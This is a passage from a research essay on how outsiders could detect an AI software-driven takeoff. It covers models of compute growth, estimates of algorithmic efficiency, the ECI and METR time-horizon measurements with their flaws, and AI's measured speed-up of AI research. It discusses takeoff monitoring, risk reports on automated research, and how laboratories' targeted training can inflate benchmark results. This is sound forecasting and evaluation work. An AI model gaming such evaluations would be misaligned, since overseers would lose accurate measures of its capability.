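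They then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute spending, in which spending stays near the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the same milestone would come seven years late. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If returns to compute are also diminishing, as the data weakly suggest, even week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

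These predicted delays are only as reliable as the model's assumptions. The model assumes there will be no software-driven takeoff, and it already fits the acceleration of 2024 and 2025 poorly. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons began to grow about tenfold a year without a matching rise in the growth of compute costs. A new method can evidently speed up capability growth for a while on its own, so compute could slow down without an immediate fall in capability growth.

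*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the link differently. In its equations, the pace of progress depends on the amount of research compute, not on how fast that amount grows. The paper assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. In its equations, more capable models also make research more productive, with a tenfold increase between a system that can automate coding and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

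The two models' predictions differ most if compute stops growing. Progress would then fade towards zero in the first model and speed up in the second. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore be an unusually good test of whether a takeoff had begun, provided that outsiders could tell when growth in research compute, and not only chip sales, had slowed.

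## Algorithmic efficiency as a signal

In the worked example above, algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold in year 4 of the takeoff, but less than twofold in year 4 of the plateau and the bottleneck. This makes efficiency growth the most useful single indicator of a software-driven takeoff.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that the chance of a takeoff depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. In its model, a takeoff on fixed hardware requires AI to do a growing share of research tasks and each chip to do more and more work on the tasks already automated. If the share grows too slowly, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. If output per chip grows too slowly, automation only spreads the same chips over more tasks. With inputs drawn from recent data, a takeoff occurs in 49 per cent of simulated runs. It occurs in none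 of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would resolve 24 per cent.

Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they estimate how much of the growth in capability came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Any error in the figures for capability or compute ends up in the estimate of efficiency.

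### Measuring what compute does not explain

The simplest method is to choose a level of capability, such as a benchmark score, and find the least training compute anyone had used to reach it by each of two dates. The analyst then divides the earlier figure by the later one and converts the ratio to a yearly rate.

Suppose the first model to reach some score, in January 2024, took 10^25 operations, and by January 2026 the most efficient model at that level took 10^24. The number of operations needed fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

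Suppose each compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, which is a modest error for a closed model. If the true figures were 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24, the compute requirement fell only 2.5-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. If the errors ran the other way, it fell fortyfold, or 6.3-fold a year. If we measured the same trend over one year instead of two, the same errors would put the annual figure anywhere from 0.8 (efficiency got worse) to 12.6.

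Estimates of algorithmic progress can be absurd when they compare models released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that difference implies a 240-million-fold improvement, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method also tends to select errors, because it looks for the model with the least training compute at each performance level, and a model whose compute has been underestimated is likely to be chosen. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher (2025) got rates as high as 200-fold a year until he corrected a few wrong entries in a database.

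A second method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues use the equation

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The variable k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The first step is to estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. The second is to measure how fast b rises at the frontier. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

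The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on only twelve models in three Llama families. Using Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of 4-fold a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of 20-fold. A lower k means that compute appears to help less, so the equation attributes more of the observed progress to better methods.

### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

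Most discussions start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fits an equation, in which model size and data become more effective each year, to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose developers had measured how well they predicted standard texts. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95 per cent interval: 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, still relied on a 2024 study for the rate of algorithmic progress.

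| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (recalculated on updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Stitched benchmarks, frontier models | 6× | 1–50× across model families |
| Same data, k from all models | As above | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Same data, regression on compute and date | All models | 20× | 7–40× |
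| Same data, fixed capability levels | Cheapest model at each level | 10× (median) | 2–400× (full range) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted mean) | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Author's best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× |

*Intervals are 95 per cent unless marked; those for Scher and for Epoch AI's best guess are 80 per cent.*

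Estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth from the same benchmark data range from 2.7-fold to 20-fold a year, depending on the statistical method. Later estimates are mostly higher, but this is poor evidence that growth has accelerated, because the estimates cover different things. The 2024 study left out post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. Anthropic has informally put post-training gains at threefold a year, without giving its reasoning. Combined with a threefold gain from pretraining, that would already give ninefold a year.

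For a while the figures seemed to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists the eight-month halving alongside a guess by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, of a fourfold gain per year, and an estimate of threefold based on the falling price of using open models. But the price of running a model can fall without the cost of training one changing, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

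A bigger source of disagreement is whose progress the estimate describes. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers match an old capability with less compute. That is usually easier than reaching a new capability, because followers can train small models on the output of larger ones. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Developers may also have trained later models more heavily for the benchmarks. A critic of Scher's essay suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, had inflated the result. Without them the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so they weren't the main cause of the high estimate.

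Catch-up determines how fast dangerous capabilities spread, but a takeoff depends on the frontier, where better methods seem to have contributed much less. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on one broad knowledge test. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Progress shared by the whole field improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period, or about 3.5 a year.

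They also found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the best and worst tenth of models from the same developer, after adjusting for release dates. At a threefold gain per year, that gap equals more than three years of progress, so one surprisingly efficient or wasteful model isn't evidence that the trend has changed.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main innovations (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Together, the innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten.

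The missing gains seem to depend on scale. In experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to early transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352. "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, contributes a further factor of 3.7. Smaller innovations bring the total gain to 3,360-fold, of which transformers and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

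That extrapolation is a weak point because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results have to hold across roughly five further orders of magnitude of compute. Small changes in the measured slope would change the total a lot. Still, the transformer's measured advantage did grow within the range the experiments covered.

If algorithmic gains grow with scale, measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas, because laboratories train larger models. Suppose a known design doubles its advantage over an older one each time compute grows tenfold, and new ideas double efficiency each year at any scale. With training compute growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, efficiency measured against the old design grows about 3.2-fold a year. If a chip shortage then holds training compute flat, the rate drops to twofold. Anyone watching only the efficiency rate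 might conclude that researchers were running out of ideas, although they were finding as many as before.

The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large modern models whose efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

One check is to measure progress at a fixed, modest amount of training compute. In the example, that rate stays at twofold during the shortage, whereas a real loss of ideas would lower it. The check is imperfect because a shortage can also prevent discoveries. Some methods look unimpressive until someone tries them at large scale, and researchers short of chips may never do so. The available data are also noisy. When Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models with similar training compute, capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year,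 depending on the amount of compute, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole.

Faster progress doesn't settle the matter either. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) notes that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. He takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks. But training compute was still growing, so nobody knows how much of the progress would have happened if it had stayed fixed.

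### How much of the gain comes from data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training data. Beren Millidge calls the usual name misleading for this reason in his essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining training recipes and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Measured together, the two improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, well below most other estimates. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, so they would miss most gains that depend on scale.

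Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gives data quality a smaller role. GPT-2's developers probably trained it on the same text many times, so a larger collection of the same quality would have helped. He estimates the gain from quality alone at perhaps two- to fourfold.

This matters for telling the regimes apart because most of the newer public collections are selected from the same archive of web pages. Better selection must eventually stop helping, and efficiency growth would then slow even if laboratories had plenty of chips and good ideas about model design. But Patel and Han cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could easily test changes to the data, which might make this kind of progress much faster.

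### The NanoGPT speed-run

Public competitions avoid the problem of secret compute figures. In the NanoGPT speed-run, contestants race to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy on eight H100 chips. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see which changes brought which gains.

In April, METR (2026) published a classification of all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, during which 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from an AI coding tool, the study's author rated how original each idea was and where it came from. Changes rated shallow (such as updating a software library) or moderate (such as a better schedule for batch sizes) together produced a speed-up of about 21-fold. Because speed-ups multiply, deeper ideas supplied the remaining factor of about 1.5. Techniques imported from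 papers and libraries contributed 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing work 3-fold, and inventions 1.6-fold. Inventions became more common, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones.

AI agents share credit with a human contributor for each of four of the 77 records, or about 5 per cent. All four came from systems built specifically for machine-learning research, and METR rated all four ideas shallow or moderate. One agent discovered that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, which people had missed for months.

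These four records are weak evidence about what AI can contribute. Recent human records look much the same, so METR doesn't conclude that AI agents have shallower ideas. The records also leave out failed attempts, the compute the agents used and the amount of human guidance. METR added in July that reports of such contributions are biased towards successes. All four records date from late 2025 or early 2026, before the current generation of models.

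Even the competition's rate of progress is ambiguous. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but the early contestants were mostly catching up with research published since GPT-2 came out in 2019. Gundlach spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets about 1.6-fold a year.

Some speed-run results do carry over to frontier laboratories. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, first appeared in the speed-run, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Other tricks work only at one model size, and the competition covers only pretraining. The speed-run could therefore give an early sign that AI agents were finding deeper ideas or setting records more often, but it can't show how fast efficiency is growing inside a frontier laboratory. As a more controlled test, METR suggests starting agents from a chosen past record and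 comparing their progress with what people achieved from the same point. Repeating this with each new model would show whether AI's contribution was growing.

### What a change in the rate would mean

If efficiency growth slowed while compute and research staff kept growing at their old rates, a plateau would be the most likely explanation, especially if progress at a fixed small scale slowed too. A bottleneck would be at least as likely as a plateau if efficiency growth slowed soon after compute growth did.

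A steady rate fits the null hypothesis, but it could be misleading. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that frontier companies may keep their best methods to themselves, so public models could follow the old trend while efficiency inside the companies grew faster.

A rising rate could mark the start of a takeoff or one of the temporary jumps described earlier. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved results on some tests as much as using about ten times more training compute would have. A gain of that size is enough to produce a temporary jump if laboratories adopt the method within a year.

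Outsiders would need years of data to see most of these changes. Suppose an analyst applies one method consistently and gets a new reading every quarter, each wrong by a factor of about two in a random direction. Suppose also that the old rate was threefold a year and the analyst knows when it might have changed. To detect a change at two standard errors, the analyst would need about three years for a fall to twofold, just over two years for a fall to 1.5-fold, and about eighteen months for a rise to tenfold. If the readings were wrong by a factor of four, each wait would be about 60 per cent longer.

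In the worked example, the takeoff reaches tenfold efficiency growth only in its second year, so this test would probably detect it late that year. A laboratory could detect it much sooner, because it knows its own training compute and can train models with old recipes at controlled sizes.

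## Capability indexes and task time horizons

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency depend on a measure of capability, and so does any claim that AI has levelled off or taken off. A single benchmark can't provide that measure for long. Models that are too weak for a test all score near zero, and models that are too strong all score near 100 per cent, so the test can be used to compare models only when their scores fall between those extremes. Frontier models now pass through that range very quickly. The ECI addresses this by covering benchmarks of very different difficulty, and METR's time horizons do so by using tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than twenty hours.

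### From benchmark scores to one number

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues describe the method behind the ECI. They assume that each model has a single ability, a, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

This is the logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope determines how steeply scores rise with ability around that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The paper used about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

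Epoch AI fixes the scale at two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose two models with those scores take an easy test and a hard one.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (130) | 50% | 12% |
| Newer model (150) | 88% | 50% |

*Invented scores.*

The older model scores 50 per cent on the easy test, so the test's difficulty equals the model's ability, 130. The newer model scores 88 per cent on it, which on the logistic curve means s(a − d) is about 2. Since a − d is 20 points, the slope is 0.1. By the same reasoning, the hard test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. If a third model takes only the hard test and scores 73 per cent, s(a − d) is about 1, so its ability is 160. Another ten points of ability would raise its score on the hard test from 73 to 88 per cent, but on the easy test only from 95 to 98 per cent.

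The values of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 are arbitrary, and an earlier version of the scale put GPT-5 at 2.7. Any other pair of values would fit the benchmark scores equally well, with the slopes and difficulties adjusted to match. Only differences between values on the scale are meaningful, so the numbers don't show that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

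Epoch AI also refits the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. In the example, results from more models might change the estimate of the hard test's slope from 0.1 to 0.125. The third model's score would then fall from 160 to 158, even though its 73 per cent result had not changed. Anyone who compares a new score with one saved months ago may mistake such a shift for progress or decline.

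Globaia, a science-communication group that charts Epoch AI's data, shows the frontier score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The frontier rose 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, or about 19 a year. Epoch AI's fitted rate for the period since September 2024 is 14 a year. Much of the difference could come from one unusually good model, because the frontier jumped in November.

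### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. When it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

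For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, while h and the slope s describe the model. The curve is the same logistic function as in the ECI, with the logarithm of time in place of difficulty. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/s).

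For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and s about 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon roughly 70 minutes. With a steeper curve, at s = 1, it would be three hours. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was smaller for earlier models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons.

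Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 12 hours. The model's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

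*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that task time horizons doubled every seven months, based on models from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the task suite, expanding it from 170 to 228 tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but growth in recent years looked faster. Another update followed in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

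| Published | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, original suite | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026, version 1.1 | 2019 to 2025, with old estimates for the earliest models | 196 days |
| January 2026, version 1.1 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days |
| January 2026, version 1.1 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days |
| Version 1.1, data to April 2026 | 2023 to April 2026 | 129 days |
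| November 2026, enlarged suite | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

The latest figure lies between version 1.1's doubling times for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. It is therefore consistent with the recent trend continuing, and shows no clear slowdown or further acceleration.

Growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the times humans take to complete tasks, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that lengthens every task time by the same proportion lengthens every horizon by that proportion too, so the doubling time stays the same.

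An error that affects only long tasks would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, the times for those tasks would be too short and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. In a January note on limitations, METR (2026) acknowledged that systematic errors in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

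### A false plateau

In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged version 1.1 as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. METR estimated its horizon at no less than 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR then added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

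The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length. Two models with horizons of 16 and 64 hours, both with a slope of 0.6, would succeed on 84 and 92 per cent of one-hour tasks, respectively, and on 50 and 70 per cent of 16-hour tasks. If all 31 of METR's long tasks took 16 hours, the better model would pass only about six more of them. Those six tasks would be the main evidence for a fourfold difference in horizon, or about seven months of progress at the latest doubling time.

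METR ran out of sufficiently hard tasks, which can look like a plateau on a chart. It published no horizons for several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and Globaia's chart of METR's data still ended at about 17 hours in November. Someone who looked only at the last few points could have concluded that progress stopped in April. The Mythos estimate was also low because, as Alexander Barry pointed out in a forum comment, the version METR tested seemed notably less capable than the one Anthropic released in April.

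A shortage of hard tasks can also make horizons look too long. In March, METR (2026) analysed how its statistical choices affected the results. Models sometimes fail very short tasks that should be easy, which flattens the fitted curve. A flatter curve crosses the 50 per cent line at a longer task length, where few tasks constrain it. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record.

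Errors in task lengths probably also inflate time horizons. METR found that one person's completion time is typically within a factor of three of a task's true length, and a researcher's estimate within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are there partly because someone overestimated their length. METR's rough and very uncertain correction would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent. Horizon estimates near the top of the range can therefore be too high or too low, and a few of them in a row are weak evidence for a plateau or a surge.

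In November, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are expensive to build and time, and models have improved by the time the tasks are ready.

### False acceleration

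Adding harder tasks can change the trend. When METR moved to version 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new suite lowered the measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The same could happen with the November update, so comparing older and newer models is safe only if METR has also measured the older ones on the new tasks.

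Training aimed at the tested skills can have a similar effect. According to the essay *How to game the METR plot*, METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, most of them cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems. OpenAI had said publicly that it was targeting these skills in its Codex models. With so few tasks, a model that passes one or two more gets a noticeably longer horizon. A laboratory can cause this without intending to cheat, because its customers want programming and cybersecurity skills.

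METR has checked for memorised answers, the crudest form of the problem, by leaving out the tasks whose solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10 per cent, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because of a handful of public machine-learning problems on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that type of problem. The check can't detect training on similar tasks, which is hard to avoid, according to METR's January note, because any task that a program can grade can also be used for training. Benchmarks therefore tend to overstate performance on real work unless their tasks are more realistic than those the laboratories train on.

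A more basic difficulty is that capability has no natural unit. Time horizons rise exponentially while the ECI rises in a nearly straight line, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that these are essentially the same trend on different scales. On METR's suite, each extra six percentage points of tasks passed corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. People's completion times grow exponentially as tasks get harder, so steady gains in score become exponential gains in hours. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 719, would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

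Distances on the ECI also depend partly on its assumptions. The logistic curve treats a rise from 50 to 73 per cent on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 73 to 88 per cent. Other S-shaped curves can fit the same scores and give somewhat different distances. Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall trend, but he doubts that equal steps on any existing scale are equal steps in capability.

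The word "exponential" on a chart is poor evidence of a takeoff, because the same data can look straight or curved depending on the scale of the vertical axis. A sudden change of slope is better evidence, because smoothly stretching that axis can bend a line but can't create a sharp corner.

An uneven scale can produce corners in a trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

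GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in February 2025. Models improving at a constant rate would have seemed to speed up as they crossed the easy stretch and slow down afterwards. But Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies a doubling about every three and a half months, or every four months after METR's rough correction for errors in task lengths. The easy stretch may explain some of the acceleration in 2024, but not the fast growth afterwards.

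### When two indexes agree

The acceleration of 2024 appears in both the ECI and METR's horizons, which seems to confirm it, but Lewis suggests that the ECI may have overstated general progress because its mix of benchmarks shifted towards the models' strengths. Many new benchmarks appeared at about that time, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as laboratories began to train models for those skills. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones.

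METR's suite might have a similar flaw, because it combines very short software actions with longer tasks. Scores began to rise faster once models had passed about a quarter of all tasks, roughly where the short ones end. If scores on the longer tasks respond more sharply to differences in ability, steady progress would make scores rise faster from that point on. Unlike the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, this explanation is compatible with growth that stays fast.

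Lewis considers the evidence for his explanation far from conclusive. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallower slope, showed no acceleration in 2024, which supports his explanation. But one benchmark may have missed a real change, and training models to reason is a plausible cause of faster progress.

Laboratories that trail the frontier could provide a further check. If a flaw in the scale makes progress seem to speed up at a particular level of capability, a laboratory a year behind should seem to speed up a year later, when its models reach that level. But a trailing laboratory may also adopt new training methods a year late, which would produce the same pattern.

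Agreement between the indexes rules out some errors, because a mistake in METR's human times wouldn't affect the ECI and a refit of the ECI wouldn't affect METR's horizons. But both indexes measure the same models, rely on the same kind of curve and give a lot of weight to tasks that a program can check. Training aimed at such tasks would raise both. Anthropic's version of the ECI has the same weakness. A different kind of measure, such as how much ordinary research work the models can complete, would be better confirmation.

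### Progress on work that is hard to check

METR's figures mostly describe computer work with clear instructions and a definite right answer. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but METR found that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, are 40 to 100 times shorter. In its January note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, so a much shorter horizon may mean only that a field is some years behind.

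The tasks also leave out much of what makes a job difficult, since they are self-contained and none requires working with other people. METR's testers start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to what a new employee could do in two hours. On some tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were roughly ten times faster than outside testers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and the testers as too few and unrepresentative.

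Models do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the result. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, agents fix real faults in open-source software and automatic tests check the repairs. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which maintainers of such software would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed. Passing shows that the code works in the cases tested, but maintainers also have to keep working on it afterwards.

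Data from inside AI companies show a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own research work with the METR horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores. At 80 per cent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, horizons on real research work would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half at the latest doubling time. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the inferred one from June to October. If that pattern held, benchmark growth would overstate growth in useful research ability, though four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend.

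The most direct evidence on judgement comes from METR's November update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. Judgement is hard to train with reinforcement learning because no program can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

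These results show that the models' judgement is weak, but not how quickly it is improving. If researchers reject every design, the score is zero whether the designs are hopeless or nearly good enough. A series of zeros could look like a plateau until the first useful design appeared, after which scores might climb quickly. To measure progress before then, evaluators would need finer grades, such as how much work an expert would have to do to make each design usable.

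## How much AI speeds up AI research

A takeoff can't begin until AI systems noticeably speed up the research that produces their successors. Laboratories need months to turn better research into a new model, so this speed-up should appear before capability starts to rise faster. The usual measure is labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers. An uplift of three means AI helps a laboratory as much as having all its researchers work three times as fast.

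Outsiders can't measure labour uplift directly. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient and depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Much of the public data for 2026 comes from Anthropic, which sells the tools it is evaluating.

### Staff surveys

Researchers' own estimates are the weakest evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. In its June essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls a large gain plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, gave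 a range of 1.4 to 2.

Surveys are more useful for tracking changes in uplift than for measuring its size. If staff always overestimate their uplift by half, a reported rise from two to four still means that the actual uplift doubled. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes an earlier survey of 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, but two surveys are comparable only if the questions and the mix of respondents stay the same.

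METR has criticised Anthropic for relying too heavily on such evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a staff survey about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", although according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, the respondent never directly said that the model was less than 50% likely to become such a replacement within three months.

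METR's other objection, which matters more for detecting a takeoff, was that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

### AI's share of code, and code per person

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, came out in February 2025.

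The share of code written by AI can't show how much faster research is going. An 80 per cent share could mean that total output has risen fivefold, if engineers write as much by hand as before and AI adds four lines for each of theirs, or that output hasn't risen at all, if AI has taken over four fifths of the old work. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, thinks engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

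Code output per person avoids the first problem. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, but it still thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

The two figures look odd together. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of an eightfold output, the other 20 per cent would be 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge, although engineers now write little code by hand. Anthropic says that its method of attributing code has gaps and that the remainder includes automatically generated files. Line counts therefore include much that isn't engineering work.

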